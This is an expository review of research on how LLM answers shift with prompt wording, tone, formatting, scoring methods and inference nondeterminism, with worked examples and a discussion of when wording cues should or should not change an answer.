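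Other researchers do find an average effect of tone, but they disagree about its direction. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, gave GPT-4o 50 questions in five tones. Accuracy was 80.8% for the very polite versions and 84.8% for the very rude ones, a gap equivalent to two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite in GPT, Gemini and Llama models, with neutral or very polite prompts beating very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and losing in five. That is more consistent than chance, though the comparisons aren't independent, because some share the same very rude results. The differences were also small, typically 2 or 3 points where the paper reports them as significant. The title of *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a comparison across languages and models, suggests that no single level of politeness works best everywhere.

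Some of these experiments change more than the tone. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) used eight levels of politeness. The wording at the polite end tells the model to "please feel free to" use the required answer format, while the wording near the rude end says that the model must use only that format. A model that takes the polite version literally could answer in another format and lose marks. Differences in scores between these prompts may therefore come from the format instruction rather than the politeness.

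### Paraphrases

How much a paraphrase matters depends on the kind of task. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured sensitivity without reference to the right answer. They take the response y that a model gives to prompt x, replace x with an equivalent prompt x′, and calculate

(1 / number of tokens in y) × |ln P(y given x′) − ln P(y given x)|

The index averages this over all pairs of equivalent prompts. For Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions, the index was 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for changes of template. An index of 1.12 means that a new template typically changes the response's probability by a factor of about 3 per token, compared with 1.09 for a spelling error.

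On multiple-choice questions, template changes had the largest effect in all eight models tested. On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect in six of the eight. The end of the prompt strongly affects the next token, as with Liu and Chu's templates, and in a multiple-choice test that token is the whole response, whereas a longer response depends more on the words of the request.

It is hard to predict which paraphrases of a question a model will answer correctly. Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, collected 11,469 trivia questions with nine rewordings each. They then tested several ways to predict whether a model would answer a given wording correctly. On the simpler of the two question sets, models asked to make this prediction themselves were right about half the time, and a classifier trained to make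 it was right 66% of the time.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of wording, because a predictor could score well just by recognizing hard questions, even if it treated all ten wordings of a question alike. A proper test would have it predict which wordings of the same question do better. The predictors struggled even when they could use the question's difficulty, so they would probably do worse on that test.

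The worst wordings seem especially hard to predict. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompts, 45 points lower than with its best. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), the same work found that such prompts are often unpredictable.

Moral and political questions have no agreed right answer, so accuracy can't show whether a model's answers to them are unstable. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) lists value-laden questions among the areas where earlier studies found unstable answers, but gives no figures. Chatterjee and colleagues' index would suit such questions, because it only compares how probable a response is under two wordings. If a model's position on a tax depends on how the question begins, the results of a survey that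 uses one wording per question partly reflect that wording.

### Larger, tuned and newer models

Findings differ on whether larger or instruction-tuned models are less sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither more parameters nor instruction tuning reliably lowered their sensitivity index. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell with size within each family and that almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions. The two studies use different measures and mostly different models.

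They do agree that adding one worked example to a prompt without any makes a model much less sensitive. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads with both one and five examples, but they didn't test prompts with none, so their results don't contradict this. The first example shows the model what an answer looks like, and later ones add less.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it, and no format was best for both. *Position* (2025) found that rewording still had a noticeable effect on GPT-4.1, and a somewhat larger one on graduate-level science questions than on film recommendations. GPT-4.1 answered 47% of the science questions and 71% of the film questions correctly, which fits the idea that a model's answers change most easily where its confidence is lowest.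 *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with five ways of specifying the output format and found that sensitivity differed sharply between the models.

Few published tests of formatting cover models released in 2026. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey, says that newer systems depend less on carefully chosen examples but remain sensitive to phrasing, output format and available tools, though this is a judgement rather than a measured result. Nobody seems to have shown whether a question mark between examples would still lower a current flagship model's score by anything like the 45 points GPT-4o lost.

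### Does the sensitivity serve a purpose?

A colon after "passage" carries no information about which stereotype the passage contains, so sensitivity to the colon serves no purpose in this task. The model may have developed that sensitivity because punctuation helped identify the kind of document during training.

The separator between examples is different because it marks where one example stops and the next begins. A line break does this more clearly than an ampersand in the middle of a line, and a person might also stumble over a prompt in which everything runs together. It is reasonable for a model to do somewhat better with a clear boundary, and telling it which character marks the boundary does help. But a clearer boundary can't justify a 6-point difference between an opening and a closing bracket.

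Tone can reasonably affect the style of a reply, but it shouldn't affect which of four energies a model picks as the answer to a physics question. Some paraphrases ask for something slightly different, so whether the answer should change depends on the paraphrase.

| Sensitivity to | Transfers between models? | Similar edits, similar effects? | Direction predictable? | Serves a purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
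| Layout of fields (Sclar and colleagues) | Barely | No | On a minority of tasks | No |
| Separator between examples (Su and colleagues) | Partly | Within some models | Partly | Partly |
| "Please" or "I order you" (Meincke and colleagues) | No sign of it | Not tested | No | No |
| Paraphrase (Razavi and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Poorly | Depends on the paraphrase |

Of the four kinds of change, layout has the least predictable effects, though the correlation between models is above zero and some separators are reliably better than others. Single-character changes have the most alarming headline numbers, but their effects follow the clearest pattern. There is strong evidence that "please" has unpredictable effects on individual questions, but a user who asks many questions can ignore them because they cancel out.

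## How much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring and noise?

A benchmark score depends on the model's replies, how they are scored, and chance. The spreads of tens of points that Sclar, Su and their colleagues found between formats could come from any of these. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring.

They tested seven instruction-tuned models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the results in two ways. The first used a fixed rule, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or counting the words a reply shares with the reference answer. The second used another language model as a judge, which was given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and classified the reply as matching the reference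 or not.

On ARC Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under the fixed rule ranged from 25% (the rate expected from guessing among four options) to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

The ranking of the models also became more stable. Rank correlation is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. These are the averages over all pairs of templates:

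| Benchmark | Models compared | Fixed rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1 and three proprietary models | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | All seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. With the judge, Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. So the difference isn't just that newer models are more robust.

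### How a right answer gets marked wrong

For multiple-choice questions, the fixed rule was log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The common version uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. This works if the reply would start with the option's letter. But one of Hua and colleagues' templates requires replies in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model that follows the instruction starts with the word "I".

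Suppose that the right answer is B. With invented probabilities for the first token:

| First token | Template asking for "I have chosen option ..." | Template ending in "Final answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| I | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| A | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| B | 0.3% | 90.0% |
| C | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| D | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Under the first template, the scorer ignores "I", picks A as the most probable letter and marks the answer wrong, even if the model would have gone on to write "I have chosen option B". Under the other template, it marks the answer right. Measured accuracy can therefore differ between templates even when the model would answer correctly under both. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a reply that opens with words such as "The answer is", so this scoring error could account for much of Gemma-2's spread, although the paper doesn't break the scores down by template.

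First-token scores can misrepresent a model's replies. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares the most probable first letter with the option the model chose in its written answer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which often opens with a phrase such as "Sure" or refuses to answer, the two differed on 51% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% by written answers and 34.9% by first tokens. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports a larger gap for the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B, which scored 50.8% by written answers and 30.2% by first tokens.

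Two scoring methods can produce similar averages while disagreeing on individual questions. In Wang and colleagues' test, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 53.6% by its written answers and 53.2% by its first tokens, but the two methods disagreed about which option it had chosen on 10% of the questions.

Scoring the text by a fixed rule causes a different problem, because replies that mean the same thing can get different scores. For NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, Hua and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one word of two matches in each direction, so the score is 0.5. If another template leads the model to write "It lasted fifty years", the score falls to 0.33.

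A well-designed scoring rule avoids most of this. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the fixed rule extracts the final answer and checks whether it is algebraically equal to the reference. The rankings were as stable with this rule as with the judge.

### Can the judge be trusted?

Accuracy would also look stable if the judge accepted nearly every reply. To check this, Hua and colleagues had three students mark 600 replies per benchmark without telling them what the study was about. The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but less closely on NarrativeQA (0.67).

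They also replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC Challenge and got nearly the same results for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own replies, but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Judges are language models, so the wording of their instructions can matter too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave each of two judges two equivalent versions of the instructions for choosing the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both versions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7 of 10. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and choosing between two responses is harder than checking a reply against a known answer. Even so, Hua and colleagues did not test a second wording of the judge's instructions, only a second judge.

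Whether the judge is right to be lenient depends on how the reply is used. If a person reads it, "B" and "I have chosen option B" are equally good. If a program searches for the exact phrase "I have chosen option", a reply of "B" breaks it. A fixed rule that marks this reply wrong measures a real failure to follow instructions, not a lack of knowledge.

### Stable averages, changing answers

The human check also shows that scoring doesn't explain all of the sensitivity. Across the 12 templates, the students judged the model right under some and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those in GPQA Diamond, the hardest set, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

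This is compatible with a standard deviation of half a point. On ARC Challenge, where the model in the human check was also Gemma-2, the verdict was constant for 86% of the questions. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, that 860 of them always have the same result, and that the model gets each of the other 140 right half the time, independently for each template. The number of right answers then has a standard deviation of

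√(140 × ½ × ½) ≈ 5.9

or 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. That is slightly more than the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues report. A very small standard deviation therefore doesn't show that individual answers are stable, because on a large test the changes mostly cancel. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for Gemma-2's judged accuracy. This must be a mistake, because 12 values with a standard deviation of 0.0046 can't lie more than 0.023 apart.)

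The judged rank correlation on GPQA Diamond is 0.90 for all seven models and 0.50 for the four open ones. But adding models that are clearly better raises the correlation by itself. If three models always beat the other four, the expected correlation is 0.75 even when the order within each group is random. The comparison among the four open models is therefore more informative, and on GPQA Diamond the template still often changed their order.

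Hua and colleagues changed only the template, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions, let them answer freely and treated equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but up to 47% of the questions got conflicting results across their wordings. For example, GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 52.3% with the original wordings and 52.7% by majority vote over all wordings, yet its results conflicted on 31% of the questions.

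Some of these conflicts are switches between a wrong answer and no answer, because the factual questions were scored as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's result for the original wording differed from the majority result on 21.8% of the questions. It was right on 9.1% of the questions with the original wording and on 6.8% by majority vote, so at most 15.9% of the questions can have a conflict that involves a right answer. The other conflicts, on at least 5.9% of the questions, must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

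Some conflicts may also come from faulty paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases with two models and had people check about 1,250 pairs; 92–98% of the pairs passed, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, average accuracy over all wordings was 3 to 6 points lower than on the original wording in every one of the 13 models, from the smallest Qwen to GPT-4.1. If about 5% of the paraphrases had lost a number or a condition, every model's accuracy would fall by about that much. The models may also have done better on the original wording because they saw those questions in training. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter screening didn't change their conclusions.

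Multiple-choice tests show similar instability. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on each question in its original wording and in five paraphrases. On average, models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

### Which earlier results survive the objection

The results most open to doubt are large changes in average accuracy that depend on one rigid scoring rule. Sclar and colleagues' most striking result was a jump in accuracy after removing two colons. Under another scoring rule, the same edit lowered accuracy, so the result isn't good evidence that the model's grasp of the task changed. We can't tell how much of Su and colleagues' largest spreads between separators would remain until someone rescores the outputs with a judge.

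Hua and colleagues' objection doesn't necessarily apply to base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Sclar and colleagues tested several base models, but Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models in *Flaw or Artifact?* A base model may not write a clear answer for a judge to read, so log-likelihood scoring is sometimes the only practical choice.

Results that don't depend on matching text are less likely to reflect scoring errors. Li and colleagues, for example, measured the effects of renaming and spacing by running the programs their models wrote, so no output could have been marked wrong just for using a synonym.

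Results about probabilities are also still valid, as long as readers don't treat them as results about answers. In the invented example, the template did change which letter was most probable. Liu and Chu found such changes in logits, and Chatterjee and colleagues' sensitivity index measures them directly. These changes matter to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to estimate a model's confidence or to sort messages into categories.

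In a survey of opinions, Wang and colleagues found that a sample answer in the instructions changed Llama-2-70B-Chat's first-letter probabilities more than its written answers. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", C was the most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instructions just asked the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

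### The noise floor

Even a perfect judge can't tell whether the edit caused a change in the output, because a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. A difference between two prompts is evidence of a wording effect only if it exceeds the noise floor, which is how much the results vary when the prompt stays the same.

Sampling is the obvious source of noise, and many researchers try to remove it with greedy decoding. This removes the deliberate randomness but not rounding errors. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

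Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of additions changes from one request to the next. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so sending the same prompt twice can produce different rounding. The operations that a model normally uses to generate text aren't affected by parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which was an older explanation.

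To see the effect, the company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. It got 80 different replies, and the most common came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

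The effect on benchmark scores can be large. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, which also appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. These are the standard deviations of accuracy in percentage points, with the 16-bit format bf16 and the more precise 32-bit format:

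| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH-500, 16-bit | MATH-500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two are reasoning models. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems, but a researcher who compared two prompts on different machines could easily mistake it for an effect of wording. More precise arithmetic nearly eliminates the variation but takes about twice the memory and time. Du and colleagues suggest a less demanding partial remedy: redoing only the last calculation, from final state to logits, in 32 bits when the top two tokens are nearly tied. This raised the share of identical outputs between two 16-bit formats on one type of processor by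 22 to 36 percentage points and added less than 4% to the running time. It stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more.

Faghih and colleagues used greedy decoding so that any variation would come from the model rather than from sampling. Hua and colleagues also used it. Neither paper's main results include a comparison with repeated runs of the same wording, so some of the disagreement they found could be rounding noise. Rounding noise probably explains little of the disagreement in replies of a few words, since even the Feynman replies didn't diverge until the 103rd token, but it could explain much more in long mathematical solutions.

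### Designing a fair test

A fair test repeats each wording many times. Suppose that researchers run two wordings of three questions 100 times each and get these invented results:

| Question | Right with wording 1 | Right with wording 2 | Chance that single runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Y | 95 | 5 | 90.5% |
| Z | 5 | 95 | 90.5% |
| Average | 50 | 50 | |

Judging by the averages, wording appears to have no effect. Single runs would usually show a change on both Y and Z, but half the time they would also show one on X. Only repeated runs of each question show that wording has a large effect on Y and Z and none on X.

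The same problem affects measures of the share of questions that a model gets right under every wording. Faghih and colleagues compare this with the share that it gets right under at least one wording, and call the difference the reliability gap. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem whatever the wording, and runs are independent, it will solve about 28% of problems (0.9¹²) under all 12 wordings and almost all of them under at least one. The reliability gap would then be about 72 points even though wording has no effect. Greedy decoding doesn't rule this out, because on a long answer each wording can amount to a fresh attempt at the problem.

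To separate the two sources for a given question, let q be the average share of right answers and R the number of runs per wording. Noise alone makes the observed shares vary between wordings, so

variance caused by wording ≈ observed variance between wordings − q(1 − q)/R

Suppose the shares for 12 wordings have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, with q = 0.5 and R = 100 runs per wording. The observed variance is then 0.0036, of which noise accounts for 0.0025. The remaining 0.0011 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.3 points. With one run per wording, the noise variance would be 0.25, which would hide any effect of this size.

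Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, did something similar with 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked for uses of a plastic bottle in ten ways, 100 times each, and split the variation in the replies into four parts:

| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
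|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The rest comes from prompts that suit some models better than others. The 36.4% doesn't isolate the effect of small edits, because the prompts also included major changes such as "You are the most creative person on the planet". The four minor variations (new phrasing, a formatting rule, a different order and spelling errors) produced ideas about as original as those from the unedited prompt. The formatting rule reduced the number of ideas, but it banned colons, which is a new request rather than a new wording. The study used only one task, so it can't show whether small edits help on some questions and hurt on others.

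Noise and the effect of wording should be measured with the same decoding settings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures noise by sampling one wording ten times, but measures the effect of wording with greedy decoding on 30 variants. Greedy decoding exaggerates small shifts when two answers are nearly tied, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. When a model refuses nearly every time, the study sensibly records the variation as undefined instead of zero, so that refusals aren't mistaken for perfect stability.

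A good test of small edits would therefore:

- fix the wordings in advance and have people confirm that they ask for the same thing
- run every wording many times with the same settings, in random order so that a busy server doesn't affect one wording more than another
- mark the replies with a judge that can't see which wording produced them, and check a sample by hand
- report the change for each question in both directions, along with the average and the noise floor

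*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested prompts for extracting information from medical records with Llama 3 70B. Prompts with similar accuracy could differ widely in how often a paraphrase changed the answer, so reporting both measures also matters for choosing a prompt.

Meincke and colleagues' comparison of "Please" and "I order you" comes closest to this design, with 100 runs per wording and results for each question. Repeating it with 12 templates on the same 198 questions would take about 238,000 replies per model. That is feasible for one-line answers but would take a lot of compute for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per reply. A smaller version would run each wording once, repeat only the questions whose results changed, and exclude the first run from the analysis so that chance changes don't count as evidence.

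## Which changes in wording ought to change the answer?

A test with repeated runs and a blind judge can establish that rewording a prompt changed the answer, but not whether the answer should have changed. That depends on whether the request changed too, which gives four cases:

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Request stays the same | A full stop added after "Name the capital of Spain", and "Madrid" both times | The same edit, and "Barcelona" the second time |
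| Request changes | "not" added to "What is the capital of Spain?", and "Madrid" both times | The same edit, and "Seville" the second time |

Most research on prompt sensitivity tests whether a model's answer changes when the prompt is reworded but the request stays the same. A model that answered "Madrid" to every prompt would pass this test perfectly, so researchers also need to check whether the answer stays the same when a change in wording changes the request.

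The table leaves out two complications. Different requests can have the same right answer, since Madrid is both the capital of Spain and its largest city. Two prompts can also ask for the same thing in words that reveal something about the person asking, or about the subject, that a good answer would take into account.

### Splitting variation into purpose and phrasing

Kunievsky and Evans measure both kinds of failure at once. They ask a model questions with numerical answers, vary what the user wants to know (the purpose, I), vary how the prompt p expresses it, and run every prompt many times. The variance of the answers v then splits into three parts:

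Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

E stands for an average. The first part measures how much the average answer changes with the purpose, the second how much it changes between phrasings of one purpose, and the third how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Dividing each part by the total gives the three shares that Kunievsky and Evans call purpose sensitivity, articulation sensitivity and model uncertainty.

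Suppose that a courier asks how many minutes a delivery route will take, and that the model's average answers are:

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 stops | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| 20 stops | 190 | 210 | 200 |

The averages for 10 and 20 stops are each 50 minutes from the overall average of 150, so purpose contributes 50² = 2,500 to the variance. The average for each phrasing is 10 minutes from the average for its purpose, which adds 10² = 100. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, repeated runs add 20² = 400. Purpose then accounts for 83% of the total variance, phrasing for 3% and repeated runs for 13%.

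The experiment used 15 everyday questions about travel, money, logistics, health and city planning. Each question had three purposes (5, 25 or 60 delivery stops, for example), 50 phrasings and 50 replies per prompt, or 7,500 replies per question from each model. Averaging the published shares over the 15 questions gives:

| Model | Purpose | Phrasing | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 5% | 86% |
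| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 5% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 8% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 6% | 61% |

Most of the variation is between replies to the same prompt. Some of that is reasonable, because the questions leave a lot open, such as the traffic on the courier's route. Part of the variation attributed to phrasing is also chance, because an average over 50 replies still has one fiftieth of the variance of a single reply. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, this accounts for 1.7 of phrasing's 5 percentage points, unless the researchers corrected for it.

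The averages hide large differences between questions. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama estimated someone's federal tax, the person's income explained 93% of the variance and the phrasing 0.3%. When Gemma 27B estimated the travel time to Sydney, the city of departure explained 1% and the phrasing 38%.

The 38% is a bad sign, but the 1% may be fine, because a good model should give nearly the same travel time for each city if they are all about equally far from Sydney. The method has no standard for how much an answer should change, since Kunievsky and Evans set out to measure consistency rather than correctness.

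### Who decides that two prompts ask the same thing?

The shares are only as reliable as the judgement that two prompts have the same purpose. Kunievsky and Evans say at one point that two prompts have the same purpose if they reliably get the same distribution of answers from the model. Taken literally, this would make every model consistent by definition, because any two prompts the model treated differently would count as having different purposes. In practice they avoid this circularity by having an outside evaluator decide which prompts have the same purpose and what each answer means.

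The evaluator was another language model, GPT-4o-mini. It paraphrased each question by translating it into other languages and back, checked that the meaning had not changed, and later extracted a number from each reply. A model that misses a change of meaning while translating may well miss it again while checking.

The next step makes such mistakes more harmful. From 500 paraphrases of each question, the researchers kept the 50 that differed most from one another. This gives variety, but it also favours paraphrases whose meaning has drifted. If 5% of the 500 (25 paraphrases) had drifted and passed the check, the selection could in the worst case keep all of them, and half of the final set would then differ in meaning from the original question.

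Meaning can also drift when people write the prompts. As a cross-check, Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4o-mini write prompts from short descriptions of a situation. The original shipping question is about sending boxes from San Francisco to Chicago, but the description for the cross-check reverses the route. They report similar patterns with these prompts for the two Llama models they tested this way.

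An evaluation can also miss an effect of wording by discarding some of the replies. Kunievsky and Evans discarded replies without a definite number and kept sampling until they had 50 that gave one. Suppose one phrasing leads a model to ask the user for more details four times out of five, and another never does. If the remaining numbers are similar, the analysis finds no effect of phrasing, even though most users of the first phrasing would get a question instead of a number.

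### Wording that carries information

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people should respond to phrasing. People rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". The usual view is that this is irrational, because the two labels are logically equivalent.

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, introduced a stricter condition, information equivalence. Two descriptions are equivalent in this sense only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. The reasoning is Bayesian. If speakers say A rather than B more often when some condition C holds, then

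P(C | speaker says A) > P(C | speaker says B)

and a listener who cares about C should respond differently to A and B.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment that tests whether speakers behave this way. Participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When each colour came up three times, 83% of the first group described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of the second. Participants in both groups tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

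A listener can work backwards from this. Suppose that someone hasn't seen the die and thinks that both kinds are equally likely. Then:

- P(one black side | "black came up three times out of six") = 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70
- P(one black side | "white came up three times out of six") = 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 0.21

The two reports describe the same rolls, but one makes it likely that the die has a single black side and the other makes it unlikely.

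Listeners pick up on such choices. Sher and McKenzie gave people one full and one empty glass, asked them to pour water from one to the other, and then asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full. Questionnaires showed that they hadn't guessed what the experiment was about.

The cue can be much weaker than in the dice experiment. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018) asked 200 people in Japan to describe a 500 ml glass holding 250 ml. Among those who read that the glass had been empty, 40% called it half full, compared with 21% of those who read that it had been full. By the same calculation, the probability that the glass started empty is 66% after "half full" and 43% after "half empty". In a second experiment,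 participants first saw a picture of a nearly empty or nearly full glass. The picture affected their choice of words, but none of them gave it as a reason.

A speaker's choice of wording can also reveal an opinion. Sher and McKenzie described a research team to participants as either brilliant or hopeless. Both descriptions gave the same proportion of successful projects. Participants were much more likely to report the brilliant team's success rate and the hopeless team's failure rate.

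If a user says that a treatment has an 80% survival rate rather than a 20% mortality rate, it may be reasonable for a model to respond more favourably, because the wording is weak evidence that survival is better than usual or that the user's source thinks well of the treatment. This evidence supports the direction of the shift but not its size. The wording also adds less information if the model already has the usual survival rate.

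It is less clear whether wording ought to change a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the best-known example, people tend to choose a programme that is certain to save 200 of 600 lives over a gamble when the options mention lives saved, but prefer the gamble when the same options mention deaths. In a preliminary experiment by Sher and McKenzie, 81% of people who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording therefore gives some information about the speaker's preference, but *Framing Effects*, their encyclopedia entry, leaves open whether this changes the usual verdict on such choices.

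### Cues that a model should set aside

An inference about the speaker can be correct without justifying a different answer. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 597 people read a short report that girls and boys had done equally well in maths tests. One version said that girls do just as well as boys, and the other reversed the two groups. In each version, the group named second is the implied standard. The researchers then asked them who is naturally more skilled at maths.

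Participants also had to copy out the part of the report that influenced them most. Of the 29% who cited none of the sentences comparing the groups, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, and 35% did after reading that boys do as well as girls. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%. In a separate task, people who were better at inferring a speaker's view from such sentences were also more likely to be swayed.

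These readers were right to infer that the writer might regard boys as the standard. But the report's evidence was the same in both versions, and a writer's assumption is poor evidence about natural ability. Holmes and colleagues suggest that some people who cited the sentences noticed the implication and discounted it. Their second experiment also used groups with no reputation for maths, such as people from Montana and Wyoming. In that experiment, noticing the sentences reduced the effect only when there was a stereotype to discount.

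The same restraint would suit a language model. It can represent the user's apparent view, and perhaps respond to it in its tone, without letting it decide a factual question. More precisely, the wording should leave an answer alone when

P(answer is right | facts, wording) = P(answer is right | facts)

Take a patient who reports chest pain. Suppose that 10% of young patients with this kind of pain need emergency care and 40% of old ones do, and that young patients make more typing errors. (All the numbers are invented.) If 80% of messages with typing errors come from young patients, and 40% of those without, then the probability of an emergency is:

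| Message | With typing errors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't give the patient's age | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28% |
| Says that the patient is old | 40% | 40% |

Once the message gives the patient's age, the typing errors add nothing, and a model that still changes its answer because of them is making a mistake. If the age is missing, the errors carry some information, but asking for the age would be far more useful than guessing it from the spelling.

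*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how such details affect the treatment choices of models and clinicians. It varies the patient's gender and the style and format of short case descriptions. Gender matters medically in some cases, and according to the paper, changing the format may hide or play down clinical information. If a treatment choice changes after such an edit, researchers have to check whether the edit removed a symptom before they attribute the change to style.

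A model can also give too much weight to how confidently a prompt is worded. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell when a prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively, and recommended that users hedge. The title of *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), a study of how patients frame medical questions, is an example of a leading question.

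An outside opinion is still evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should count. Suppose the symptoms make diagnosis A four times as likely as B, and a relative insists on B. If relatives are twice as likely to insist on B when B is right as when A is right, the odds of A over B fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and A is still the better answer. The relative's tone should matter only to the extent that people who sound certain are right more often.

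Responding to cues like these can help a model predict text, even when an assistant should ignore them. If carelessly written questions tend to get careless answers online, a good predictor will assign a higher probability to worse answers after a typing error, much as it can use a missing full stop as a sign of informal text. But the person who made the error still wants the best answer available.

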